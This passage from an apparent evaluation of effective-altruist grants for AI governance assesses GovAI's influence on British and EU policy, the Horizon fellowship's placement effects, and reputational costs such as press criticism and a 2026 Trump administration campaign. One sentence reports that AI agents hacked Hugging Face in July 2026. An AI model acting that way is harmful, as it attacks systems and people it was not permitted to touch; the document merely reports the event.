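Hogarth did not mention GovAI. This is only weak evidence against its influence, because he was mostly describing technical tests and GovAI mainly does policy research. His list helps more in judging Open Philanthropy's grants as a whole, since it had also funded RAND, Redwood Research and the Center for AI Safety. The taskforce would probably have looked much the same if Open Philanthropy had withheld only its grants to GovAI, but Hogarth would have had fewer experts to call on if it had never funded AI safety.

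GovAI's influence is easiest to see in the career of Jade Leung. She helped found GovAI at Oxford, then moved to OpenAI, where she was one of the frontier paper's lead authors. By November 2025 she was both the institute's chief technology officer and the prime minister's AI adviser. GovAI may deserve some credit for her later work, but OpenAI also trained her, and she might have reached government without either. Several former GovAI fellows have also joined the institute, though GovAI does not say how many or what they did there.

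GovAI therefore supplied some of the taskforce's vocabulary and probably gave it useful advice and staff. Sunak, Hogarth and the company heads have much better claims to have created the taskforce and set its purpose.

Sunak's government converted the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, with far more money than its American or European counterparts. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the institute tested his company's models with the speed of a start-up. Labour kept it after winning the 2024 election and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025, in what the UK government (2025) called a reset. Its first public report on trends in AI drew on two years of tests, and the institute was still testing leading models in late 2026. The government has also launched a separate taskforce on AI strategy under Lord Vallance. The UK government's *AI to power change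 at the heart of government* presents this taskforce mainly as a way to promote growth and improve public services.

Britain has been slower to regulate. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful models, and that October GovAI helped run a workshop on the expected bill. In July 2025, when Ritchie and colleagues were still proposing a regulator for advanced AI, the government had not introduced the bill, possibly because it feared losing American investment. GovAI had better access in Britain than anywhere else, yet it could not get the government to act on the central argument of the frontier paper.

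### The EU's rules on general-purpose AI

The EU's AI Act mostly regulates uses of AI, but it also places duties on companies that make general-purpose models. The duties are heavier for models that could pose a "systemic risk", and the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations could. Groups funded by effective altruists wanted rules of this kind, but that alone doesn't show that they influenced the Act.

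The basic idea predates the frontier paper, so the paper cannot have been its source. The European Commission's original draft of 2021 did not deal with general-purpose AI, but member states began to discuss adding it later that year. Their agreed position of December 2022 included it, and they had done most of the work on that position before ChatGPT came out on 30 November. Anderljung and colleagues explained that they had avoided the term "general-purpose AI" because the EU was already using it.

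ChatGPT's release then made the subject urgent. The European Parliament's position of June 2023 required companies that made general-purpose systems to be transparent with the businesses building on them, but exempted open-source systems. According to Ritchie and colleagues, the separate category for systemic risk came later, in response to the small number of very large models that seemed likely to dominate the market.

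That category is the part of the Act that most resembles the frontier paper. Both single out a few highly capable models and suggest identifying them by the amount of computation. But the EU's threshold is ten times lower, so it covered a handful of existing models, while the paper's example would have covered only models larger than any yet trained. Ritchie and colleagues do not say who proposed the category, though Anderljung was one of those colleagues and would presumably have known if GovAI had played a leading part.

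Many others were trying to influence the Act. The Future of Life Institute, which published the open letter calling for a pause, had been lobbying in Brussels for rules on general-purpose AI since before ChatGPT. Open Philanthropy had given it four grants between 2015 and 2018, but estimated that less than 35 per cent of each went to AI governance. Even if the Future of Life Institute's lobbying changed the Act, those grants would deserve little of the credit. Some critics of effective altruism also wanted the rules. In April 2023 the AI Now Institute, which focuses on the power of technology companies, argued that the Act should not exempt general-purpose AI.

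In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy, three of the EU's largest members, opposed binding rules for the underlying models and proposed codes of conduct instead. Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, both young AI companies, stood to gain from lighter regulation. The Parliament insisted on binding rules, and the negotiators compromised on light duties for most models and heavier ones for the largest.

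The outcome was uncertain until the last few weeks, so even a little advocacy by any of the groups involved could have mattered. Showing that an EA-funded group changed anyone's position would require a negotiator's testimony or dated drafts. Without such evidence, the Parliament, the member states and ChatGPT explain most of what happened.

GovAI's one specific claim about the negotiations is that its 2023 report on the risks of open-sourcing highly capable models "is referenced in the EU AI Act trilogue", the three-way talks between the Commission, the Parliament and the member states. GovAI does not say who referred to the report or why. The final Act fits the report's argument, because it gives open models no exemption from the duties for systemic risk. The papers from the talks might show whether the report affected the Act's content.

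The evidence of GovAI's influence is much better for the period after the Act passed. The Act relied on a code of practice to explain how companies could meet their duties. Anderljung was one of the vice-chairs who led the drafting, and his part covered models with systemic risk. Other GovAI staff advised the Commission's research centre on which models the Act covers, and at least one former fellow joined the EU's AI Office, which supervises the rules. GovAI clearly contributed to how the rules work in practice. The size of its effect depends on whom the Commission would have chosen instead of Anderljung and how differently that person would have written the code.

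The Act came into force in August 2024. As passed, it imposed duties on the makers of general-purpose models from August 2025 but did not let the Commission fine them until August 2026. An evaluator writing in 2026 can therefore say something about how companies prepared for the rules, but very little about whether the rules have prevented harm.

### What GovAI says about its own impact

GovAI has grown quickly. The figures below come from its annual reports for 2023 to 2025. The fellowships are three-month programmes for people who want to start or change careers in AI governance.

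| Year | Spending | Full-time staff at year end | Fellows | Applications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $3.9 million | About 20 | 24 | 670 |
| 2024 | $6.07 million | 30 | 36 | 9,700 |
| 2025 | $11.9 million | 40 | 74 or 81 | 18,000 |

The report for 2025 puts the number of fellows at 74 in the director's introduction and 81 in the chapter on training. Only 81 matches the report's stated growth of 125 per cent.

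GovAI says about 60 per cent of its alumni are in longer-term AI governance jobs a year after their fellowship. Most of the others are studying, hold temporary posts or work in another field. Former fellows have gone to the British institute, the EU's AI Office, the US Department of Commerce, the US Senate, RAND, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic.

These are impressive destinations, but the 60 per cent does not measure GovAI's impact. In 2025 GovAI received about 220 applications for every place, so the people it chose were likely to do well anyway. If 45 of every 100 fellows would have found similar jobs without the fellowship, it added 15 people to the field rather than 60. Some of those 15 may also have taken jobs that other good candidates would have filled.

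In a 2024 survey, the average respondent estimated that the fellowship had advanced their career by a year and raised their future impact by 50 per cent. Respondents know their own careers better than any evaluator does, but they were guessing what would have happened without the fellowship, and they had reason to feel grateful. GovAI does not say how many alumni replied, and those the fellowship helped most may have been more likely to answer.

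A count of jobs also doesn't measure what people do in them. A former fellow at OpenAI would appear as a success in GovAI's figures whether they persuaded the company to test its models more carefully or helped it argue against regulation.

Evaluators who rely on counting can also credit two grantees with the same work. Lennart Heim joined GovAI as a fellow with little experience, became one of its best-known researchers on computing power, and left in early 2024 to lead a team at RAND. GovAI called him an advertisement for its training and claimed that his work had shaped policy in the United States and Britain, while RAND can claim whatever he has done since joining it.

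GovAI's evidence for the influence of its research is mostly citations. It reports that witnesses cited the frontier paper in testimony to both houses of Congress, as did an international scientific report on AI safety. The witnesses were outside experts rather than officials. GovAI also supported later work on the scientific report, including by supplying two of the report's writers. The citations show mainly that specialists took the paper seriously.

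In one of GovAI's examples, the policy came before the paper. GovAI's report for 2023 mentions a paper proposing that companies renting out computing power should check who their customers are, and says the US government was now exploring such measures. The government document it links to is the order on foreign cloud customers that Trump signed in January 2021, about two years before the earliest work the report covers. GovAI does not say its paper caused the order, but a hurried reader could easily think so.

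GovAI recently built its first full database of what its alumni have done since leaving. If it also tracked applicants who narrowly missed a place, it could begin to measure how much difference the fellowship made.

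## Policy fellowships and the people they place

GovAI's fellows have to find policy jobs themselves after their three-month fellowships. The Horizon fellowship helps place people in Washington offices and pays their salaries while they work there, so a funder can list where each fellow went and what each did next. The list is a good start for an evaluation, but it doesn't show what the fellows would have done without the money or who would have worked in those offices instead.

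### How the Horizon fellowship works

Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's co-founder, had the idea for Horizon while recruiting staff for CSET. He explained in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023) that many people knew the technology well but had no policy experience, which made them risky to hire, and that there were few programmes he could send them to. Open Philanthropy hosted the project for its first cohort, in 2022, and Horizon then became a separate non-profit.

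Applicants for Horizon's 2027 cohort answer written questions, go through interviews and reference checks, and do a short paid work test. They need to know a field such as AI or biotechnology but don't need a policy background. According to Horizon's call for applicants in Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career*, those selected train part-time and remotely from January to March, learning how the federal government works and how to write memos for officials. They then spend about two months approaching federal agencies, congressional offices and think tanks, with introductions and interview practice from Horizon. Most receive several offers and choose one.

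The host gets a full-time specialist whose work it directs and whose salary Horizon pays. Junior fellows earn $78,000 a year and spend six months at a think tank. Fellows earn $130,000 a year and senior fellows at least $190,000, and both serve for one year, which they can sometimes extend to two.

In a January 2026 job advertisement, *Senior Program Associate (Accelerator & Fellowship)*, the Horizon Institute for Public Service reported that it had placed more than 80 fellows since 2022 and was training and placing another 35, its largest cohort yet. In its call for applicants later that year, Horizon said that over 90 per cent of its alumni had moved into full-time jobs in policy and government. Founders Pledge, writing when Horizon had placed about 50 fellows, put the share at 100 per cent.

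Horizon's figure combines government jobs with other policy jobs, including those at think tanks. Open Philanthropy's list of the first cohort places ten of the 15 fellows at think tanks, three at executive agencies and two in the Senate. A fellow could start at a think tank, stay there and count as a success without ever working in government. The figure also doesn't measure how long alumni kept their jobs.

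### TechCongress and RAND

TechCongress has placed technologists in congressional offices since 2015. It says no funder provides more than 20 per cent of its budget, so it depends less on any one donor than Horizon did at the start. By December 2025 it had placed 130 fellows, of whom 35, or 27 per cent, had become full-time congressional staff, according to its *From Fellows to Staffers* (2025). Aleena Khan reports in *11 Years of TechCongress Recruitment & Selections* (2026) that another 15 started in January 2026.

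RAND's fellows mostly do research at RAND. The listing *Fellows, Center on AI, Security, and Technology* describes six-month posts, renewable for up to three years, with stipends of $40,000 to $200,000 in the United States. RAND's job advertisement *AI Policy Research Resident* lists the National Security Council, Congress, Anthropic and OpenAI among the places where alumni of its technology policy centre have gone, but it does not give a placement rate.

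The difference between 27 per cent at TechCongress and over 90 per cent at Horizon is weak evidence of which programme is better, because the two count different outcomes. TechCongress counts only people who stayed on as congressional staff, while Horizon would count an alumnus who moved to the Commerce Department or a think tank as a success.

Stricter definitions give even lower figures. The researcher Sarah Schacht traced 438 people who had held fellowships with Code for America, the Presidential Innovation Fellows or Fuse Corps, three programmes that bring technologists into public service. Only 76, or 17 per cent, were still working in government two jobs later, according to FedManager's *New Report Explores Early Innovation Fellowship Programs and Government Employment Outcomes*. Some former fellows had no public trace online, so the true figure may differ.

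### Why a retention rate is not an effect

Horizon's figure, like GovAI's 60 per cent, probably includes people who would have had such careers anyway. Horizon's selection makes this more likely. Zwetsloot said that Horizon has to choose people willing to work for public-sector pay in the long run, and that it avoids paying so much that it attracts people who aren't.

Several members of the first cohort had begun policy careers before the fellowship. One had been a senior director of congressional and federal relations at the American Psychological Association and, before that, a policy fellow at the National Science Foundation. Another had worked on arms control at the State Department. A third had already been a fellow at CSET, where the new fellowship placed her again.

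Founders Pledge interviewed several current and former fellows, who all said that Horizon had meaningfully influenced their decision to enter public service. This is some evidence of an effect, especially for people who came from engineering or medicine, but it has the same limits as GovAI's survey of its alumni. Founders Pledge thought it was too early to judge the effect on careers with confidence.

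### Fellows compared with finalists

In *Getting Your Foot in the Door*, Sciepura, Wall and Linos (2025) estimated that effect for other fellowships by comparing fellows with finalists. A shorter account of the study (Linos, Sciepura and Wall, 2025) defines finalists as applicants who reached the last stage but whom the programme either did not select or did not place. The study followed 2,141 people from 17 cohorts of applicants to four American programmes: Foster America, Govern For America, the Presidential Management Fellows Program and the Public Rights Project. Their job histories came from Revelio Labs, which compiles public professional profiles, and ran from ten years before each application to as much as nine years after it, giving 31,153 yearly observations.

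The researchers used difference-in-differences, which compares how much each group changed instead of where the groups ended up. Suppose 10 per cent of future fellows and 15 per cent of future finalists worked in government before they applied, and 65 and 40 per cent did afterwards. The fellows' share rose by 55 points and the finalists' by 25, so the estimated effect is 30 points. Comparing only the later shares would give 25, because it would ignore the finalists' higher starting share. The study used a "staggered" version of the method, which allows for cohorts that began in different years.

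In the year after the fellowship, fellows were an estimated 30 percentage points more likely to hold a federal, state or local government job than they would have been if their careers had changed as the finalists' did. The gap then shrank but was still statistically significant eight years after the fellowship began. The researchers found no evidence that the gap arose because finalists were out of work or studying. More finalists than fellows had taken jobs in universities, consulting, law and business.

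Yet 57 per cent of the finalists also worked in government at some point after the fellowship period, so many of them found another way in. The fellowships therefore probably had some of their effect by getting people into government sooner or keeping them there longer. The 57 per cent figure cannot be subtracted from a programme's retention rate, because it counts anyone who held a government job at any time over several years, whereas the 30-point gap compares the groups in a single year.

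Elizabeth Linos gave a plausible explanation in an interview with Harvard Kennedy School. She argued that many young people want to work in government but give up on its slow and confusing hiring process, which takes an average of 98 days for federal jobs. Fellows can apply once, and some agencies can hire them directly when the fellowship ends. Linos also mentioned the prestige of a fellowship and the support of a cohort, but the study could not separate these causes.

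The comparison between fellows and finalists also could not rule out every difference between the groups. Difference-in-differences removes differences that stay constant, such as a lasting preference for public service, but not those that grow. If the interviewers were good at spotting people whose commitment to government was increasing, the fellows would have pulled ahead of the finalists even without the programme. Ten years of earlier history is only a partial check, because many applicants had been students for much of that time. Some finalists who were never placed may also have accepted better offers elsewhere, which would exaggerate the effect.

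There are further reasons for caution in applying the result to AI fellowships:

- Foster America and the other three programmes put their fellows in government jobs, whereas two-thirds of the first Horizon cohort went to think tanks.
- AI specialists can earn far more in industry. Without a fellowship more of them might never enter government, which would make the effect larger, but more of them might also leave afterwards, which would make it fade faster.
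- A rejected Horizon applicant can try TechCongress or another AI fellowship, so more of the comparison group may get in by a similar route.
- The Trump administration has dismantled the Presidential Management Fellows Program, and the government that those fellows joined may have been easier to enter than today's.

Since these reasons pull in different directions, 30 points is a fair starting estimate for Horizon, but 10 or 40 would not be surprising.

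### What 100 fellowships add

The table starts with a headline figure like Horizon's for 100 hypothetical fellows and estimates how many people they add to the government. It uses published figures where they exist and guesses for the rest.

| Fellows who... | Number | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Complete the fellowship | 100 | Starting point |
| Take full-time jobs in policy or government | 90 | Horizon's call for applicants |
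| Work in government itself a year later | 60 | Guess, since Horizon publishes no separate figure |
| Would not have been in government that year without the fellowship | 30 | Sciepura and colleagues |
| Hold jobs that nobody comparable would otherwise have filled | 10 | Guess that offices would have filled two-thirds of the 30 jobs |

The result depends heavily on the last two steps. If the fellowship raises government employment by only 10 points and offices would have filled 80 per cent of the jobs anyway, 100 fellowships add 2 people. If it raises employment by 40 points and offices would have filled half the jobs, they add 20. The headline figure would be 90 in both cases.

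The cost per person also depends on which number is used. Open Philanthropy spent about $191,000 per fellow on the first cohort, so 100 fellowships at that rate would cost about $19 million. That is roughly $213,000 for each of the 90 alumni in policy and government, or $1.9 million for each of the 10 additional people.

The fellowship also has benefits besides adding people to government. All 100 fellows worked for their hosts during the fellowship. The 30 who would have been in government anyway may have got better jobs or arrived better prepared, and some of those at think tanks may influence policy from outside. But the 30-point effect applies to the first year and shrinks after that.

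### Who would have had the job otherwise

The last step in the table subtracts displacement, which is what is lost when a fellow takes a place that someone else would have filled. Displacement is probably lower during the fellowship than afterwards, because while Horizon pays the fellow's salary, the office can still spend its own money on another employee.

A Horizon fellow could still take a place from a fellow in another programme, but more offices seem to want fellows than can get them. While planning the fellowship in 2021, Open Philanthropy noted that 100 offices had been interested in 30 congressional fellows from the American Association for the Advancement of Science in 2019, so at least 70 must have gone without one. TechCongress had received seven offers for each of its fellows in 2020, but this is weaker evidence because one office may make offers to several people.

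The shortage probably varies by office. A committee that writes AI legislation can attract good candidates with or without Horizon, so a fellow there probably displaces someone capable. A fellow in an obscure office may displace nobody, but will usually have less influence on policy. Displacement may therefore be greatest in the placements that look most impressive in an annual report.

Zwetsloot's favourite early example was a fellow who helped run the Department of Health and Human Services' free Covid test and mask programme, in a new office that might have had trouble finding staff. If he was right about the office, the fellow was unlikely to have displaced another hire. But the only member of the first cohort at that department had already worked on biological and chemical threats as a contractor for the Defense and State departments. She might well have found other government work,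 in which case the fellowship mainly changed which problem she worked on.

An office that keeps a fellow after the fellowship ends has to pay the salary itself. In late 2025 a TechCongress fellow became a policy adviser to Senator Cynthia Lummis, covering AI and export controls among other subjects. A senator interested in those subjects would presumably have assigned them to someone anyway. For permanent jobs like this one, the evaluator should assume that someone else would have filled the post unless the office says it would have left it empty.

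A fellow's effect is whatever he or she did that a replacement would not have done. In 2022, Senator Martin Heinrich's office took a fellow with a doctorate in physics who had worked at Nvidia, helping the Department of Energy use its supercomputers. He supported the Senate AI Caucus and the office's work on technology and energy. A capable generalist could have prepared meetings and summarised bills for the caucus. The fellow's effect would be anything that depended on knowing the hardware, such as noticing that a draft definition of a supercomputer covered the wrong machines. An evaluator could look for changes of that kind in successive drafts.

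The replacement might also have worried more about jobs or biased software than about catastrophe. Zwetsloot says that Horizon takes no policy positions and teaches none to its fellows, but critics in the press suspect that many fellows share their funder's outlook. If they do, that difference in priorities is part of the fellowship's effect, and whether it is a benefit depends on who is right about the risks. If fellows don't share that outlook and the replacement would have been just as skilled, the placement changed very little.

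### An evaluation a funder could run

Horizon could measure much of this at modest cost, because its selection process already produces a comparison group. It would need to keep every finalist's name and score, and ask applicants when they apply for permission to contact them over the next ten years.

A funder could go further and pay Horizon to choose by lottery among candidates near the cutoff. Interviews and a short work test can identify the strongest applicants, but they can hardly show that the candidate in 35th place is better than the one in 40th. With a lottery, the evaluator no longer has to assume that the careers of candidates with similar scores would otherwise have developed in the same way. The lottery would measure the fellowship's effect only on borderline candidates, but that is the effect a funder needs to know when deciding whether to pay for a larger cohort.

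The evaluator should then contact fellows and finalists on the same schedule, perhaps one, three, five and eight years later, and record whether each person works in government, at a think tank or at a company, how senior the job is, and whether it involves AI or biosecurity. The evaluator should also ask what other help the finalists received. Some may have joined Horizon's Career Accelerator, which offers mentoring and grants to people who want to work in AI policy. Counting them as having received no help from Horizon would make Horizon as a whole look less effective than it is.

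One cohort would be too small for a useful estimate. If 60 per cent of 35 fellows and 30 per cent of 35 finalists were in government a year later, the 30-point gap would have a margin of error of about 22 points, so the true effect could be anywhere from 8 to 52 points. Five cohorts of that size would narrow the margin to about 10 points, so Horizon would need to keep records for several years.

Measuring displacement requires interviews with the hosts. The evaluator should ask each office what it would do without a fellow before the fellow arrives, because after a year of free help the office will find it hard to say that anyone could have done the work. Most fellows turn down at least one offer, so the evaluator could also ask the offices they turned down, a year later, whether they had hired someone else, found a fellow from another programme or left the work undone. These offices are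 an imperfect comparison because fellows choose the offices they find most promising. But if most of them had soon found someone with similar expertise, the table's guess that offices would have filled two-thirds of the jobs would be too low.

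## Reputation, backlash and other costs

Horizon's fellows gave Congress free technical help, but in October 2023 they also featured in a Politico story about billionaires buying influence over AI policy. An evaluator who counts only the help will overstate what the grants achieved. The table lists the main kinds of cost and the signs of each.

| Cost | What an evaluator would look for |
|---|---|
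| Lost trust in a grantee | Offices stop taking its fellows, agencies drop planned contracts, or other donors leave |
| Hostility to a policy because of who backs it | Politicians reject a rule that they would accept from someone else |
| Organised opposition | New lobby groups and election money aimed at the grantees' proposals |
| Damage to allied causes | Global health, animal welfare or other AI research loses donations, recruits or official support |
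| Dependence on one funder | Grantees shrink when the donor changes course, avoid criticising it, or share the blame for its other activities |

The table omits hostile articles and speeches because they matter only if they lead to one of these results. Costs, like benefits, count only if they would not have occurred without the grants, so opposition that would have arisen anyway is excluded.

### Politico and the Horizon fellows

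The most direct charge in Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (13 October 2023) concerned ethics. Tim Stretton of the watchdog Project On Government Oversight argued that congressional fellows should not work on subjects in which their funder has a policy interest. Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's director, replied that the fellowship pursues no policy goals, doesn't screen applicants for their beliefs about long-term AI risk and doesn't steer fellows to particular offices. The dispute is about propriety, since federal law allows non-profits to pay fellows' salaries.

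Zwetsloot's answer on screening was incomplete. In a document last updated in August 2022, Open Philanthropy said the programme would consider candidates "who share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks". It also said the programme valued ideological diversity and expected no particular worldview.

David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, thought that paying fellows through Horizon looked like an attempt to hide where the money came from. Four days later, Fortune (2023) wrote that Open Philanthropy was "covertly" wielding influence. "Covertly" was an exaggeration, since Politico had found many of the placements on Horizon's own website and Open Philanthropy had published the first grant. Skaggs's complaint applies better to the later funding, because Open Philanthropy would not give a total and Zwetsloot did not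 answer when Politico asked what share of Horizon's funding still came from Open Philanthropy.

Other critics objected to the fellows' supposed priorities. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that talk of extinction would distract lawmakers from biased software, misinformation and lost privacy. Suresh Venkatasubramanian of Brown University said that Congress has a short attention span and might act on AI only once. Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesman, said that the organization also funded many people who did not share its worries about catastrophe, and RAND's spokesman said that analysts could study both kinds of risk. If the critics were right, Congress would have passed a law on present harms had it not been distracted. The Senate's forums on AI led to no significant legislation in 2024, so Congress did not use its one chance on catastrophic risk either. The fellows'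 concerns may still have taken up committee time, but nobody has identified a bill that failed as a result.

The most awkward finding concerned an email that RAND's Jeff Alstott sent in April 2023, the month of Open Philanthropy's first gift to RAND. It contained a detailed proposal for licensing advanced AI and went to several people in the Omidyar Network, a group of policy organisations. Alstott said he had shared the proposal with about 40 congressional staff from both parties, and asked the recipients to keep the document and his name off the public internet. RAND explained that the proposal was not yet final and said the gifts had no bearing on its recommendations. Think tanks often circulate drafts, but the request for secrecy made this look like a plot. RAND could have avoided that suspicion by publishing the proposal.

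A week after that story, *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* (Matsakis, 2023) reported that several well-funded AI policy groups, most of them linked to effective altruism, had appeared in the capital. The Washington Examiner later repeated Stretton's criticism and added that Jason Matheny, RAND's president, had once sat on Horizon's advisory board.

Horizon does not seem to have lost many hosts, since its largest cohort came more than two years after the article. Some offices may still have quietly refused to take a fellow, and the programme's growth could hide that loss of goodwill. Horizon could settle this by publishing how many offices asked for a fellow each year before and after the article.

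### The House Science Committee and RAND

On 14 December 2023, six members of the House Science Committee, including its Republican chairman, Frank Lucas, and its senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, wrote to NIST, the agency setting up the US AI Safety Institute. NIST officials had told the committee's staff on 2 November that they intended to fund AI safety research by two outside groups, apparently without competition or public notice. The officials did not mention the plan at a public session later in November or at a briefing on 11 December.

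The lawmakers did not name the two groups. Politico's report, reposted as *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank*, identified one as RAND, citing two anonymous sources, an AI researcher and a policy specialist at a large technology company. Both sources said RAND's ties to Open Philanthropy worried members and staff. In a footnote, the lawmakers gave a RAND report on AI and biological risks as an example of work without academic peer review.

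Lucas's spokeswoman would neither confirm nor deny that RAND was involved. NIST said it was considering a competitive process and had not made a decision. RAND did not answer Politico's questions about the partnership.

This is stronger evidence of harm than the Horizon article, because the complaint came from both parties and from people who oversee NIST. But the letter's objections, about the lack of competition and peer review, would apply to any think tank about to receive public money this way. The connection to effective altruism depends on the anonymous sources, one of whom worked in an industry that the new institute might constrain. To blame the loss on Open Philanthropy's gifts, an evaluator would need to show that NIST dropped a planned grant to RAND and that the gifts were the reason. NIST's emails from those weeks might show both. Senator Ted Cruz's 2024 letter to Matheny attacked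 the funding openly, but he already opposed the executive order that RAND had helped draft.

### Organised opposition in 2024

In March 2025, Open Philanthropy's chief executive, Alexander Berger, gave the funder's own account of what had gone wrong. Berger (2025) wrote in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* that governments were less interested in AI safety in 2024 than in 2023, and that a better organised and more vocal lobby had formed against safety rules. California's governor vetoed a bill that would have protected whistleblowers at AI companies and required developers to assess risks before releasing a model. France renamed the next international safety summit the AI Action Summit and made safety a minor part of it.

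Berger was unsure how much of the opposition was "structurally inevitable". Some of it seemed easy to explain, since investment in AI was growing and worries about safety had become prominent before the technology had done any large public harm. But he had not predicted opposition on this scale. He wondered whether safety advocates had made avoidable "oversteps" and could have prepared better for a more hostile climate. His examples were the first version of the California bill, which seemed to have mobilised some thoughtful and influential opponents, and the quarrel with advocates of open-source AI, which he considered damaging.

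Berger had an interest in blaming structural causes, so his willingness to consider mistakes deserves some weight. But he raised them only as a question, and about safety advocates in general. An overstep counts against the grants only if a grantee made it or if it would not have happened without the grants.

The California veto may have done less damage than it first seemed, because the state adopted a different law on frontier AI in September 2025. If a milder bill would have passed in 2024, overreaching with the original bill delayed regulation by about a year. But legislators may have accepted the 2025 law partly because the original bill made it look moderate, in which case overreaching did little harm and may have helped. An evaluator could check whether the original bill's opponents also opposed its amended version and the 2025 law, since hostility to every later version would be lasting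 damage.

The link between the grants and the dispute over open-source AI is easier to trace. GovAI published a report in 2023 on the dangers of openly releasing highly capable models, and Alstott's licensing proposal was meant to "constrain the proliferation" of advanced systems. Developers who build on free models had a practical reason to object, regardless of who had paid for the research. The hostility was to the grantees' proposals, so more tactful fundraising would not have prevented it.

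### The campaign of September 2026

The Trump administration turned against effective altruism after a summer of alarm about AI. In July a swarm of AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. By mid-September Elon Musk and the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were calling for slower AI development. On 14 September Trump told Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, that the idea of AI taking over was a hoax.

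The Pentagon posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) reports that the under secretary Emil Michael called the ideology behind AI safety "pretty dystopian", and that David Sacks said groups linked to the movement belonged to a "Doomer Industrial Complex". On 17 September, *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) described effective altruists as the administration's chosen enemy. The same day, *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (Crozier, 2026) questioned the independence of organisations that had been warning about AI.

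A week later, a memo by a political adviser to Trump who worked outside the White House was circulating inside it, according to Curi and Caputo (2026) in *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO*. The adviser accused the effective-altruist movement of building "the AI-doom pipeline" and of preferring "shrimp over families", a reference to its work on animal welfare, and named Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as one of the people who built the network.

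Anthropic's leaders have tried to distance themselves from effective altruism. Amodei denies being a member, and his sister Daniela, the company's president, said in 2025 that she did not identify with the term. Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, conceded in eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) that some of the movement's ideas are strange enough for people to misread, and said it should explain itself better. Shortly before the campaign began, Berger said in *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) that the label carried "a lot of baggage", although he still believed in using reason and evidence to help others.

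Effective altruism also drew hostility from critics who were not Trump's allies and were not trying to stop the regulation of AI. In *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, Gyauch-Lewis (2026) argued from the left that the Silicon Valley elite had embraced the movement as an excuse for hoarding wealth. In *How Silicon Valley uses 'effective altruism' for moral laundering*, Scharpf (2026) pointed out that effective altruists had not invented cost-effective charity.

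Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, offers a plausible motive for the administration's attacks on the movement. Officials feared losing ground to China, and they feared that a slowdown would sink a stock market that AI shares had lifted. By attacking an unfamiliar movement, they could try to discredit worries about AI before Congress turned them into law. The movement was an easy target because 70 per cent of those who answered a 2024 survey of its members leaned left. The main person under attack was a chief executive rather than a grantee. If this explanation is right, the administration objected to slower AI development and would have done so without any grants to think tanks.

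### The donors' stake in Anthropic

Critics also charge that the funders stood to profit from the policies they paid for, and much of the factual basis for this charge is undisputed. Dustin Moskovitz took part in a $124 million investment in Anthropic in 2021 and was for a time a non-voting observer on its board. In 2023 Luke Muehlhauser, who led Open Philanthropy's work on AI governance, was one of the company's four directors. Matheny joined Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust that September, while he was spending Open Philanthropy's gifts to RAND. Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's former chief executive, is married to Daniela Amodei and now works at Anthropic.

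This is an obvious possible conflict of interest. Levine told Politico that Muehlhauser had no financial interest in Anthropic, and RAND said it had reviewed Matheny's position and that he had none either. Moskovitz said he had invested for the sake of safety and that any returns would go to philanthropy.

Moskovitz later acted on that promise. According to a New York Times article quoted at length in *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026), he and his wife, Cari Tuna, moved their Anthropic shares into a non-profit in early 2025 so that they would not profit personally. The stake was worth billions of dollars when Anthropic went public in November 2026. Moskovitz said the couple had invested "to promote safety, not racing", and that Anthropic and its rivals should slow down. Levine declined to name the non-profit.

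The transfer refutes the crudest version of the charge, that the couple funded AI policy to enrich themselves. They still have some interest in Anthropic's success, because the non-profit will have more to give away if the company prospers. As long as the non-profit's name is secret, outsiders can't check whether it pays for policy work.

Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* deals mainly with employees. Staff who investigate grants must update a list of their relationships and financial interests at least once a year, and the organisation's lawyers can bring in an independent reviewer or remove the person from the investigation. Staff may not trade shares on a restricted list. The public summary does not mention the main donors' holdings, even though Tuna, one of those donors, chaired the organisation in 2025.

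A conflict of interest does not always affect decisions, so the evaluator should look for signs that this one did. It cannot have affected Open Philanthropy's grant to launch CSET in January 2019, because Anthropic did not exist yet. If it affected later grants, the evaluator should expect to find that grantees favoured rules that helped the company.

Licensing is the usual example. Raji argued that it would entrench the largest firms because only they could cope with it. Levine replied that rules for frontier models would burden only companies with vast resources. Many experts disagreed, and the critics have an economic case, since a start-up that wanted to build a frontier model would face the same rules with less money. But Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, had said publicly in June 2023 that he opposed licensing because it "looks like picking winners". Alstott and Matheny were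 therefore recommending a policy that Anthropic said it did not want.

Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted licensing, and Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, but this was a grant and bought no shares. Altman had also led a $50 million investment in Moskovitz's software company, Asana, in 2016, but that deal gave Moskovitz no stake in OpenAI.

There is good evidence of a conflict of interest but little evidence that it changed what grantees recommended. Companies' public statements are an imperfect guide to their interests, and licensing might have helped Anthropic whatever Clark thought. The conflict damages grantees' credibility whether or not it changed their recommendations. Naming the non-profit and publishing its grants would be an easy way to reduce that damage.

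### How much opposition would have come anyway

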